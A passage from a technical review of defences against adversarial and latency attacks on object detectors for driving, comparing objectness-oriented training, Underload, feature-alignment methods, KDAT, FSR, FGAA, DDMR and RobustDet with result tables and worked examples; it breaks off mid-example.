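| Attacks on objectness loss | 49.43 | 48.83 | 33.30 | 32.69 |
| Strongest of the three attacks | 42.26 | 41.86 | 34.77 | 33.61 |

The "up to 21% and 12%" in the abstract are again mAP points, gained over the undefended detector under the objectness attack. The gain is 49.43 − 28.43 = 21.00 on KITTI and 34.77 − 22.17 = 12.60 on COCO_traffic. The two figures come from different training methods. The KITTI figure is for the detector trained on objectness attacks alone. The three-loss algorithm gained 13.83 points on KITTI.

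Plain adversarial training on the total loss gained 11.22 points on KITTI, so targeting objectness accounted for a little under half of the 21-point gain. On COCO_traffic, the three-loss algorithm beat plain adversarial training by only 0.19 points under the objectness attack.

Choi and Tian suspect that the gradients of the classification and localisation losses conflict more on KITTI, so it helps to ignore both and train on objectness. Their evidence is a t-SNE map of attacks on one KITTI image, where the classification and localisation attacks formed separate groups and the objectness attacks partly overlapped both. They may be right, but a map of one KITTI image can't show that two datasets differ. They also report no repeated runs, and with only about 3,700 training images from KITTI, some of the gap between methods could be due to chance.

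The paper's larger omission is the clean accuracy of the trained detectors. MTD lowered SSD's clean accuracy on VOC by 24 points, so the drop here may not have been small.

### Attacks on the detector's speed

A latency attack is meant to delay the detector's output. Phantom Sponges and Daedalus can do this by flooding NMS with false boxes. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a third attack, aimed at small on-board computers, which raises the confidence of as many candidate boxes as possible. Beyond a certain number of candidates, the running time of NMS grows with the square of the number of candidates.

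At 30 frames per second, the detector has 33.3 milliseconds (ms) for each image. Wang and colleagues express the limit on NMS as

$$\alpha\frac{|C|^2}{S} + \beta\frac{|C|}{B} < T - T_{\text{backbone}}$$

$|C|$ is the number of candidate boxes, $S$ is the speed at which the graphics processor computes IoU, and $B$ is the bandwidth for moving data between it and the main processor. $T$ is the time allowed per image, $T_{\text{backbone}}$ is the time the network needs before NMS, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are scaling factors measured on the device. Suppose the network takes 15 ms, which leaves 18.3 ms for NMS. If for 1,000 boxes the first term is 2 ms and the second is 1 ms, then $n$ thousand boxes take $2n^2 + n$ ms, and the device can process about 2,800 boxes in time. Twice as many boxes would take about 68 ms, nearly four times as long.

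Underload, a defence by Wang and colleagues, uses adversarial training to keep the number of boxes below this limit. It trains on attacks against the objectness loss rather than each latency attack's own loss. To justify this, they attacked VOC images with the Overload loss and with the objectness loss and compared the detector's outputs. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction, was between 0.875 and 0.95. When the classification loss replaced the objectness loss, it was between 0 and 0.2. The objectness loss is therefore a good proxy for the Overload loss, at least on these images.

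The second part of Underload's method is a mask that removes the training perturbation from real objects and leaves it on the background. Wang and colleagues chose the background because they found that latency attacks fill it with false objects first, since creating one there takes a smaller change than creating one on top of a real object. Leaving the real objects undistorted is meant to reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

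The mask starts at the full size of each object's box. If the trained detector still produces more boxes under attack than the hardware can process, Wang and colleagues shrink the mask and retrain it from the original weights. In their tests on VOC, larger masks gave better clean accuracy, while robust accuracy peaked when the mask was about 0.9 times the object's size.

### Speed recovered, accuracy lost

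On a Jetson Orin NX, an NVIDIA computer small enough to build into a vehicle, Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, cutting the time per image from about 77 ms to 23 ms, well within the 33.3 ms limit. Wang and colleagues timed the detectors on VOC images, so the result shows that the defence works on this hardware but not how fast the defended detectors would run on road scenes.

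They did measure accuracy on road scenes, using Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), a driving dataset with 70,000 training and 10,000 test images. They also trained detectors with MTD and with Choi and Tian's method, which appears below as "objectness-oriented". These are the mAP figures for YOLOv5s, in percent:

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, Phantom Sponges | VOC, Overload | BDD, clean | BDD, Phantom Sponges | BDD, Overload |
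|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 50.7 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| MTD | 57.7 | 54.7 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| Objectness-oriented | 55.9 | 53.3 | 49.2 | 33.8 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| Underload | 68.9 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 34.6 | 25.1 | 26.5 |

On VOC, Underload reduced clean accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 15.6 for MTD and 17.4 for the objectness-oriented method. On BDD, it reduced clean accuracy by 16.1 points, and its lead over MTD shrank to 0.6 points on clean images and 2.0 under the Overload attack. With YOLOv8s, the reduction on BDD was 14.1 points.

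The mask probably helps less on BDD because vehicles and pedestrians fill only a little of the image. A mask over such small objects protects very little, so Underload becomes almost the same as ordinary training on objectness attacks. Whatever the cause, VOC results would have been misleading about how much this defence reduces performance in road scenes.

The BDD results also give a rough idea of clean accuracy, which Choi and Tian's paper does not report. Their method lowered YOLOv5s's clean accuracy from 50.7% to 33.8%, but this was a rival group's version of the method, tested on a different detector and dataset.

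Against weak attacks, the defence can lower the detector's score more than the attack does. In these tests, Wang and colleagues limited the overall size of the perturbation (its L2 norm), not the change to each pixel. At a norm of 10, an undefended YOLOv5s scored 71.8% on VOC under Overload, compared with 68.6% with the Underload defence. At the norm of 70 used in the table, the undefended detector was useless.

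### How serious the slowdown is

The slowdown depends heavily on the detector. The supplement to *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) gives times on the Jetson Orin NX with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks faster. Overload slowed an undefended YOLOv5s from 19.2 to 87.7 ms, and Underload brought this down to 19.9 ms. Overload slowed an undefended YOLOv8s only from 18.2 to 21.7 ms, which is still within the 30-frame limit.

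Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, describe an independent test called EVADE that gives further reasons for doubt. It tested Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a refinement of Phantom Sponges on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes. The analysis also found that, with NMS on a graphics processor, an attack could not produce enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 ms. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who used a limit of 33.3 ms, but it means that whether the attack matters depends heavily on the time limit.

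Some remedies may take fewer resources than retraining. *Latency Attack Resilience in Object Detectors* traces the slowdown to minor page faults, a type of interruption in a computer's memory management, and proposes switching between implementations of the detector depending on the system's state. This could restore speed without reducing accuracy on clean images, though it would not by itself remove the false objects.

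Replacing NMS protects the detector but can move the delay to the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked three NMS-free detectors on KITTI. Detector time stayed within 1% of normal, but the tracker had to match all the false objects. With the ByteTrack tracker and a budget of 8, total time rose by between 9% and 47%, and no frame missed the 33 ms deadline. With a different tracker and a budget of 32, total time for one of the detectors rose to 13.5 times normal, and every frame missed the deadline.

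### The attacks left out

Choi and Tian tested their trained detectors only against PGD on the objectness loss and the total loss, at the budget used in training. They did not try larger budgets or attacks that only hide objects. An attack on the whole objectness loss can succeed mainly by creating false detections, so good results against it do not show that a pedestrian is harder to hide.

This gap is more worrying for Underload. Wang and colleagues tested only latency attacks, and their mask removes the training perturbation from real objects, where an attacker trying to hide an object would most naturally add one. An attacker who knew about the mask could concentrate on those pixels.

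Neither study tested adversarial patches, and training on objectness may not protect against them, even though patches that hide objects typically lower the detection confidence, for example through the objectness loss, as *AdROD* (2026) explains. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, while these detectors were trained on pixel changes of at most 4 (Choi and Tian) or 1 (Underload) out of 255. Even when *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) trained YOLOv10 directly on patches, adversarial training alone was not enough to protect it.

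## Correcting the shift that attacks cause in features

MTD, CWAT and the objectness methods change the attacked images that a detector trains on. Their weight updates come from the loss at the output, which has no term for the intermediate features. Feature correction directly reduces the shift that an attack causes in those features, either during training or with an extra module that runs inside the trained network.

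No published defence for driving detectors appears to be called "deviation calibration", and "calibration" usually means something else in this field. *A re-calibration method for object detection with multi-modal alignment bias* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deals with misalignment between a vehicle's sensors. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, 2023) deals with confidence scores. A detector's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration in this sense is a poor measure of resistance to attack. If an attack lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.1, and one in ten boxes with a score of 0.1 is correct, the scores are still well calibrated, but the detector discards the pedestrian. Conformal calibration, which adds error margins with a statistical guarantee, also deals with outputs and not with features.

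### Measuring the deviation

The simplest measure of feature deviation is the squared distance between the two sets of features. Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FGAA*, propose another, the overlap ratio, which compares the channels that respond to each image. A channel is a grid of features produced by one filter, with one value for each position in the image. The calculation has three steps:

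1. Average each channel over all positions, which gives one number $g_j(x)$ for channel $j$.
2. Count a channel as active if its average is at least $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, of the largest average.
3. Compare the set of active channels for the clean image, $A(x)$, with the set for the attacked image, $A(x')$.

$$\text{OR}(x, x') = \frac{|A(x) \cap A(x')|}{|A(x) \cup A(x')|}$$

This is IoU applied to sets of channels instead of boxes. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

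Suppose a layer has six channels with clean averages of 2.0, 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0. The threshold is 0.27, so channels 1, 2 and 3 are active. On the attacked image the averages are 1.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The threshold is now 0.24, so channels 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active. Five channels are active in at least one of the images and two are active in both, so the overlap ratio is 2/5 = 0.4.

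The ratio misses some large deviations. If an attack doubled every feature, the same channels would remain active and the ratio would stay at 1. It would also stay at 1 if the features of a pedestrian moved from one side of the image to the other, since the averages contain no positions, which a detector needs even if a classifier may not. Kuang and colleagues also compare activations by position, which partly makes up for this.

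On CIFAR10, adversarial training nearly doubled the overlap of active channels for the two classes that Kuang and colleagues examined first, birds and frogs. They then compared ten training methods and concluded that higher overlap goes with greater robustness. The match is only rough. Among three established forms of adversarial training, TRADES had the highest overlap, but MART was more accurate under 20-step PGD (55.2% versus 53.1%). These experiments all used classifiers on small images, so they do not show how well overlap would predict a detector's robustness.

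### Matching clean features during training

Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, added feature correction to the adversarial training of detectors. They start from a limit on how far a perturbation can grow inside a network:

$$\|f_M(x+\delta) - f_M(x)\| \;\le\; \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{M} L_k\Big)\, \|\delta\|$$

$L_k$ is the Lipschitz constant of layer $k$, the largest factor by which that layer can enlarge a change to its input. $f_M$ stands for the features at layer $M$, here the last layer of the backbone.

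This limit covers every possible perturbation. Xu, Huang and Pan's method reduces the left-hand side only for the attacked images used in training, and it does not control the limit. A defence can also constrain the layers, as *LipSSD* (2026) does for a single-shot detector.

Xu, Huang and Pan propose two targets for the features of an attacked image. Knowledge-distilled feature alignment (KDFA) trains the detector, called the student, to produce features for the attacked image that resemble a teacher's features for the clean one. The teacher is the same detector trained on clean images and then frozen. Self-supervised feature alignment (SSFA) uses the student's own features for the clean image as the target, so it needs no teacher.

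Both methods first average each channel over all positions. They then compare the results by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. With both methods in use, training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(x+\delta) + \alpha L(x) + \beta\big[1 - \cos(f(x+\delta),\, t(x))\big] + \gamma\big[1 - \cos(f(x+\delta),\, f(x))\big]$$

where $L$ is the detection loss, $f$ the student's averaged features and $t$ the teacher's. The term with $\beta$ is KDFA and the term with $\gamma$ is SSFA. In the SSFA term, training treats the clean features as fixed. Otherwise it could close the gap by moving the clean features towards the attacked ones.

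If two channels have clean averages (2, 1) and attacked averages (1, 2), their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. If the attacked averages are instead (4, 2), the penalty is zero even though both have doubled. Ignoring this increase could matter because Kuang and colleagues found that attacked images produce larger activations than clean ones, at least in classifiers.

The attack budget was 0.01 of the brightness range in training, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale, and three times as large in testing. The figures below are mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5. "Attacked" figures are averages over PGD attacks of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. The VOC detectors were trained on three-step attacks and the COCO detectors on one-step attacks.

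| Training | Faster R-CNN, VOC, clean | Faster R-CNN, VOC, attacked | YOLOv3, VOC, clean | YOLOv3, VOC, attacked | YOLOv3, COCO, clean | YOLOv3, COCO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.2 | 13.7 | 60.4 | 20.1 | 49.0 | 8.9 |
| MTD | 82.1 | 17.3 | 58.1 | 20.6 | 48.8 | 8.8 |
| SSFA | 82.4 | 19.0 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 49.9 | 10.3 |
| KDFA | 82.3 | 21.7 | 67.2 | 24.0 | 50.6 | 11.0 |
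| KDFA and SSFA | 82.5 | 26.0 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 51.0 | 12.0 |

The two methods together nearly doubled Faster R-CNN's score under attack. With YOLOv3 on VOC, they raised the score by 7.3 points on clean images and 4.0 under attack. The teacher contributed more than the self-comparison (SSFA) in every column except Faster R-CNN's clean score. When YOLOv3 trained on one-step attacks on VOC, SSFA alone lowered its score under attack from 20.1% to 18.9%, so matching the two views of an image does not always help.

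On COCO, an undefended YOLOv3 scored 54.5% on clean images and 6.5% under attack. The combined method scored 3.5 points lower on clean images and 5.5 points higher under attack. These gains may be smaller against a strong attacker, because the scores under attack are averages that include the weaker one-step attack.

Clean accuracy falls by far less than the 24 points that SSD lost with MTD, but feature alignment explains only part of the difference. Xu, Huang and Pan also mixed clean images into the training and used a smaller budget, and MTD too kept much more of its clean accuracy with these settings.

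### Separating objects from the background

*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) identifies two weaknesses in this combination and proposes unified decoupled feature alignment (UDFA) to remove them.

The first is a conflict between the targets. KDFA pulls the attacked features towards a fixed teacher, while SSFA pulls them towards the student's clean features, which change with every update. Suppose one feature has the value 10 in the teacher, 7 in the student on the clean image and 4 in the student on the attacked image. KDFA pulls the 4 towards 10, and SSFA pulls it towards 7. UDFA adds a third term that pulls the student's clean value towards 10 as well, so that the targets come together. With $S$ for the student's features and $T$ for the teacher's, the three terms are

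$$L_1 = \|S(x') - T(x)\|, \qquad L_2 = \|S(x') - S(x)\|, \qquad L_3 = \|S(x) - T(x)\|$$

Xu, Chu and colleagues support the third term with the triangle inequality, $L_1 \le L_2 + L_3$, and claim that the two sides are equivalent when distance is the sum of absolute differences. This holds in the example above, where 6 = 3 + 3, but not in general. If the student's clean value were 12 and its attacked value 9, $L_1$ would be 1 and $L_2 + L_3$ would be 5. The case for the third term therefore rests on experiments with three detectors, in which it raised clean AP by 1.1 to 1.4 points and changed AP under attack by −0.2 to +0.6 points.

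The second weakness is the averaging over positions. UDFA compares features position by position, at several scales, and averages separately over objects and background:

$$L_i = \frac{\gamma_{bg}}{N_{bg}} \sum_{h,w} (1 - M_{h,w})\,(S_{h,w} - T_{h,w})^2 + \frac{\gamma_{fg}}{N_{fg}} \sum_{h,w} M_{h,w}\,(S_{h,w} - T_{h,w})^2$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at positions that belong to an object and 0 elsewhere. $N_{fg}$ and $N_{bg}$ are the numbers of features in the object and background regions. $S$ and $T$ are the two feature maps that a given term compares. The weights are 1 for objects and 6 for the background, because the object regions produce larger gradients.

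Suppose a pedestrian covers 10 of 1,000 positions, and the squared deviation averages 4 at those positions and 0.1 on the background. In a plain average over the image, the pedestrian accounts for 29% of the penalty. UDFA averages each region separately and weights the pedestrian by 1 and the background by 6. The terms are then 1 × 4 and 6 × 0.1, so the pedestrian accounts for 87%.

Adding the object term had surprisingly little effect. Compared with aligning only the background, it raised clean AP by 0.3 to 0.4 points and changed AP under attack by between −0.4 and +0.8 points.

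The main results on VOC are for GFLV2, a one-stage detector. The figures below are AP in percent for its version with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes them lower than the scores in the previous table. The attacks are PGD with a budget of 8. Det-AdvProp is the training scheme from *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*.

| Training | Clean | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
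|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, undefended | 54.9 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Plain adversarial training | 53.1 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| MTD | 53.4 | 23.2 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| KDFA and SSFA | 53.6 | 23.3 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| Det-AdvProp | 55.8 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| UDFA | 56.1 | 22.6 | 12.4 | 9.4 |

UDFA was slightly more accurate on clean images than the undefended detector, which is unusual for adversarial training. It also did best against the two stronger attacks. However, its score fell by more than half when the attack went from one step to four, and four steps is a weak test, since ten or twenty are common in the other work on detectors.

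The abstract's larger gain of 2.2 points in clean AP comes from a variant with a ResNet-50 backbone. This variant keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, and uses only the clean-image statistics after training. With ResNet-34, the same change raised clean AP from 56.1% to 57.3% but lowered average AP under attack from 14.8% to 10.6%.

On COCO, UDFA raised the clean AP of GFLV2 from 39.7% to 41.8%, and from 22.1% to 23.9% on small objects. The detector with UDFA trained for longer than the undefended one, but ordinary training for the same time lowered AP to 38.6%, so the extra time does not explain the gain.

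The COCO results under attack were much weaker. Detectors trained on a subset of 25,000 images fell from 34.6% on clean images to about 9% under attack, while those with ordinary training fell from 31.6% to about 7%. Xu, Chu and colleagues number the attack strengths from 0 to 8 but don't say whether the numbers refer to steps or to the budget.

### Training a detector to ignore a patch

Matching clean features is harder when the attack is a patch, because the patch hides part of the scene, and a detector cannot recover the features of a bumper it cannot see. *KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) solves this by training the student to match the teacher's features for a version of the image in which a black area replaces the patch.

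KDAT (knowledge distillation with adversarial tuning) starts with two copies of a trained detector. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and the student trains on clean images and on versions of the same images with patches. Its loss has four terms:

- The detection loss compares the student's output with the true boxes and classes.
- The feature map loss compares features after the detector has begun to process them, for example at the output of a transformer's encoder. This is the term that uses the masked images.
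- The classification loss compares class probabilities. It uses IoU to find predictions by the student and the teacher that cover the same area.
- The fourth term depends on the type of detector. For Faster R-CNN it compares objectness scores, and for DETR it compares the representations from which the detector predicts its boxes and classes.

Each term is the sum of a clean part and an attacked part, with adjustable weights. The clean part keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary images, where plain adversarial training often reduces accuracy. While the student's detection loss on clean images is below the teacher's, KDAT uses the student's clean features as the target.

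The COCO experiments needed only 200 training images. They used three kinds of digital patch: DPatch, Google's adversarial patch, and masked PGD, which applies PGD inside a patch. These are the scores in percent:

| Detector and patch | Clean, undefended | Clean, KDAT | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, KDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, DPatch | 58.9 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 50.1 |
| DETR, Google | 54.8 | 57.9 | 31.0 | 43.5 |
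| DETR, masked PGD | 53.4 | 55.9 | 32.7 | 43.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, DPatch | 48.3 | 50.6 | 22.9 | 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, Google | 51.9 | 50.1 | 16.4 | 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, masked PGD | 49.6 | 52.0 | 22.3 | 34.3 |

Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues report gains of 2 to 4 mAP points on clean images and 10 to 15 on attacked ones. The results in the table mostly match these figures, except that Faster R-CNN lost 1.8 points on clean images in the test with Google's patch. Plain adversarial training did much worse on clean images with this detector, falling to 30.8% in the same test.

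KDAT adds nothing to the detector's running time. DETR still took 34 ms per image, while PAD, a defence that processes the image before detection, took over 42 seconds. This difference is a strong argument for making the correction during training when the detector is for a vehicle.

Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues also tested KDAT against printed patches on retail products, where it scored 22 points higher than the undefended detector. The test set had only 30 attacked images, all photographed in a shop, so this result may not carry over to driving.

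### Correcting features inside the running network

Other defences add a module that changes the features each time the network processes an image. RobustDet, the adaptive detector by Dong and colleagues, also includes a feature reconstruction step. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) presents a module called FSR that clearly illustrates how such a correction can work, although its experiments used only classifiers.

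Earlier methods of this kind switched off features that seemed to cause errors. Kim and colleagues argue that those features still contain useful information, and that it is better to adjust them. Their module first runs a small network that gives each feature a reliability value $m$ between 0 and 1. This splits the features $f$ into a robust part and a non-robust part:

$$f^+ = m \odot f, \qquad f^- = (1-m) \odot f$$

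The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature is multiplied by its own value of $m$. A second small network, $R$, computes a correction for the non-robust part. The module then adds the two parts together again. Since $f^+ + f^- = f$, the result simplifies to

$$\tilde{f} = f + (1-m) \odot R(f^-)$$

The module therefore changes features most where it scores them as least reliable. For example, if three features (4, 2, 3) have reliabilities (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and $R$ outputs (1, 1, −2), the corrected features are (4.1, 2.2, 1.2). The first two barely change, and the third loses more than half its value.

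An auxiliary classifier trains the module. It has to predict the true class from the robust part and the most likely wrong class from the non-robust part. This teaches the first network which features cause the error. The classifier then has to predict the true class from the corrected non-robust part, which trains the second network.

FSR improved several kinds of adversarial training. Kim and colleagues report the largest gain, 8.57%, for TRADES on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, under 20-step PGD. Training FSR requires one true class and one likely wrong class per image, but a road scene contains many objects, so applying it to a detector would take more than inserting it into the backbone.

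FGAA (fine-grained activation alignment), the module that Kuang and colleagues designed to raise the overlap ratio, also changes individual features. Each FGAA module contains a small classifier that assigns every feature a weight for each class. During training, the module multiplies the features by their weights for the true class. After training, the true class is unknown, so the module uses the weights for the predicted class. If an attack has changed the prediction from "bird" to "frog", the module strengthens the features that support "frog".

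FGAA's loss trains both the network and the modules to classify the attacked image correctly. It contains no direct comparison with clean features, so any increase in the overlap ratio is a side effect.

On CIFAR10, plain adversarial training reached 45.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 83.6% on clean images. FGAA raised these to 62.2% and 86.2%. Under the C&W attack, which tries to make a wrong class score higher than the right one, FGAA's accuracy was 86.6%. This is higher than on clean images, which should not happen with an effective attack, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

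### Removing features that detection does not need

A detector may also rely on features that have little to do with the objects in the scene. According to *Improving Deep Detector Robustness via Detection-Related Discriminant Maximization and Reorganization* (Choi, Lan and Tian, 2025), each such feature gives an attacker another way to change the output. The paper's method, DDMR, concentrates the information that detection needs in fewer feature dimensions and deactivates the others.

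A made-up linear score shows why this could help. Suppose 10 useful features have a weight of 0.5 each, and 90 irrelevant ones have a weight of 0.05 each. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 can change the score by

$$0.1 \times (10 \times 0.5 + 90 \times 0.05) = 0.95$$

Without the irrelevant features, the largest change is 0.5. The clean score should barely drop, because the removed features carried no information about the object. The attacker can still shift the useful features, so the method only reduces the problem.

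Choi and colleagues also report that DDMR brings the classification and localisation gradients closer together. That would ease the conflict that led Zhang and Wang to attack the two losses separately, and it makes the attacks used in training stronger.

DDMR is the only method here with results on driving data. Choi and colleagues tested four detectors on KITTI and COCO and report that robustness on KITTI increased by up to 12.4% without adversarial training and up to 28.0% with it. It is unclear from the abstract whether these figures are mAP points or relative increases. For a detector that scores 40% under attack, a gain of 28 points would mean a score of 68%, while a relative increase of 28% would mean 51.2%. They may be mAP points, as the percentages in Choi and Tian's 2022 abstract were. The baseline for the 28.0% is also unclear from the abstract. The gain would be much more impressive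 over a detector with adversarial training alone than over an undefended one.

### When the attacker targets the correction

All of these methods assume that smaller feature deviation makes a detector more robust, but the deviation depends on the attack. Suppose a layer turns two inputs into two features, $x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1 - 3x_2$. If an attack raises both inputs by 0.1, the features change by 0.2 and 0. If it raises the first input and lowers the second by the same amount, they change by 0 and 0.6. Training against the first attack could eliminate the deviation it causes and leave the second attack as strong as before.

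The size of a deviation can also be a poor guide to its effect on the detector's output. Suppose the detector's head gives the first feature a weight of 5 and ignores the second. The smaller deviation, in the first feature, then changes the score by 1.0, while the larger one, in the second, has no effect. A defence has to reduce the deviations that affect the heads' outputs, under attacks that were not used to train it.

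Neither of the papers on KDFA, SSFA and UDFA reports how much feature deviation remained after training, so it is hard to tell whether alignment worked for the reason given. Both tested the methods only against PGD on the detection loss. These methods leave no extra module in the finished detector, so ordinary white-box PGD attacks the whole model. A more demanding test would use more steps and random restarts, and include attacks that directly maximise feature deviation.

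A module that stays in the network gives the attacker a new target. Kuang and colleagues tested this by running attacks against different parts of FGAA. They ran the same attacks on CAS, an older method that suppresses whole channels. These are accuracies on CIFAR10 under 20-step PGD, in percent:

| What the attack targets | CAS | FGAA |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| Final output only | 89.8 | 92.3 |
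| Final output and modules, equally weighted | 49.3 | 62.8 |
| Both modules, without the final output | 44.3 | 58.9 |
| First module only | 43.4 | 40.9 |
| Second module only | 89.7 | 92.8 |

Attacks on the final output alone made both networks more accurate than they were on clean images, so the gradient from that output was evidently useless for finding an attack. One possible cause in FGAA is that it selects weights by predicted class. This selection switches abruptly from one set of weights to another, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow.

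Attacking only the first module reduced FGAA's accuracy to 40.9%, which is below the result for CAS and below the 45.5% that plain adversarial training reached under ordinary PGD. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 reduced accuracy further, to 38.5%. Kuang and colleagues' main results use an attack that targets the output and the modules together, so their figure of 62.2% overstates how well FGAA withstands an attacker who knows about it.

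AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, did not reveal the problem. It left FGAA at 62.7%, more than 20 points higher than the attack on the first module did. Testing a defence with a strong general-purpose attack therefore does not replace testing it with an attack designed for that defence.

Kim and colleagues took more care to avoid this kind of false robustness. FSR uses continuous reliability values because a hard 0-or-1 choice would block the gradient. They also report an ensemble score, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all four of their main attacks. However, these are standard attacks, not ones designed to target the module. The abstract by Choi and colleagues mentions white-box and black-box attacks on DDMR but no attack designed against it.

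Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on KDAT. The attacker needed 8% to 10% more iterations to mislead the defended detector than the undefended one. This extra work is unlikely to deter attackers, because they can compute a patch in advance and print it many times.

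## RobustDet: a detector that adapts to whether its input is attacked

The detectors described so far apply the same filters to every image, attacked or not. RobustDet, which Dong and colleagues built on SSD, adjusts its mix of filters for each image depending on whether the image looks attacked. They chose this design because they think MTD loses so much accuracy on clean images when clean and attacked images require conflicting changes to the same weights.

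### The conflict between clean and attacked images

Dong and colleagues looked for this conflict in a detector already trained with MTD. Each trial used two random batches of images, A and B:

1. Measure the detector's loss on batch B.
2. Train the detector on batch A for five updates.
3. Measure the loss on batch B again and subtract the first value.

The supplement by Dong and colleagues reports 3,000 trials. The loss on B fell for most images when both batches were clean, as it should, but rose for most images when one batch was clean and the other attacked. Training on attacked images did more harm to clean ones than the reverse.

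The attacked images were made using the detector's weights from before the five updates. An attack usually weakens when the weights change, which would tend to lower the loss on these images. The loss rose anyway, so training on clean images probably does raise the loss on attacked ones. However, MTD as published never trains on clean images, and a detector trained on both from the start might show less conflict.

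A second analysis compares gradients. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the loss on clean images with respect to the weights, and $g_2$ the gradient on attacked images. Dong and colleagues define the "gradient entanglement" as

$$R = \frac{g_1^T g_2}{|g_2|^2}$$

A small update that follows $g_2$ lowers the attacked loss in proportion to $|g_2|^2$ and the clean loss in proportion to $g_1^T g_2$. $R$ is therefore roughly how much the clean loss falls for each unit that the attacked loss falls. For example, if $g_1 = (2, 1)$ and $g_2 = (1, -3)$, then $R = (2 - 3)/10 = -0.1$, and an update that lowers the attacked loss by 1 raises the clean loss by about 0.1.

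Dong and colleagues argue that $R$ should be close to zero in a well-trained robust detector. Such a detector has already learned the features that clean and attacked images share, so what it still has to learn is specific to one kind or the other, and the two gradients should be nearly orthogonal. In the MTD detector, $R$ was often large, and in the first few layers it was sometimes negative.

The negative values fit the diagnosis. The large positive ones are harder to interpret as a conflict, because they mean an update for attacked images also helps with clean ones, so the loss changes are better evidence.

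The conflict seemed worse for classification than for localisation. Attacking the classification loss increased it much more than attacking the localisation loss increased the localisation loss, and robust detectors' boxes were less wrong under attack than their labels. The two losses have different scales, so the size of the increase alone is weak evidence. But NMS also relies on class scores, so classification errors can spoil detections whose boxes were accurate.

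### The adversarial image discriminator (AID)

Before RobustDet looks for objects, a separate network called the adversarial image discriminator (AID) examines the image. Its output is a list of $M$ weights that add up to 1:

$$D(x) = (\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_M)$$

None of these weights is labelled "clean" or "attacked". The AID learns to give similar weights to images of the same kind and different weights to images of different kinds. Its training loss compares three images at a time, an anchor $x^a$, an image $x^p$ of the same kind and an image $x^n$ of the opposite kind:

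$$L_{\text{aid}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N_T} \Big[ JS\big(D(x_i^a)\,\|\,D(x_i^p)\big) - JS\big(D(x_i^a)\,\|\,D(x_i^n)\big) + \gamma \Big]_+$$

$N_T$ is the number of such triplets in the batch. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical lists of weights and grows as they become more different. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The penalty is therefore zero when the opposite-kind example is further from the anchor than the same-kind example by at least the margin $\gamma$, which Dong and colleagues set to 0.6.

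This margin is hard to satisfy. Suppose the AID outputs two weights, (0.9, 0.1) for every clean image and (0.1, 0.9) for every attacked one. With natural logarithms, the divergence between the two outputs is 0.37, so the loss for each triplet is still 0 − 0.37 + 0.6 = 0.23. The loss reaches zero only when the split is a little more extreme than 98 to 2. Training therefore pushes the AID to be nearly certain, partly so that an attack has to change its output a lot to change the decision.

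### Filters mixed for each image (AAconv)

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image or across the features from the layer before. RobustDet replaces the ordinary layers with adversarially-aware convolution (AAconv). Each AAconv layer stores $M$ versions of its filters and combines them with the weights from the AID:

$$\dot{\theta} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, \theta_i$$

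Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th version of the filter, and $\dot{\theta}$ is the filter the layer uses on the current image. Because the layer mixes the filters before convolving, it runs only one convolution per image, however many versions it stores.

A made-up detector for thin poles shows the effect. It has two filters, each covering three pixels in a row:

$$\theta_1 = (-2,\, 4,\, -2), \qquad \theta_2 = (0,\, 1,\, 0)$$

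The first responds when the middle pixel is brighter than its neighbours, while the second responds to brightness alone. Suppose a pole has the pixel values (1, 2, 1), a plain bright wall has (2, 2, 2), and the detector reports a pole when the output is above 1.

For a clean image the AID outputs (0.9, 0.1), and the mixed filter is

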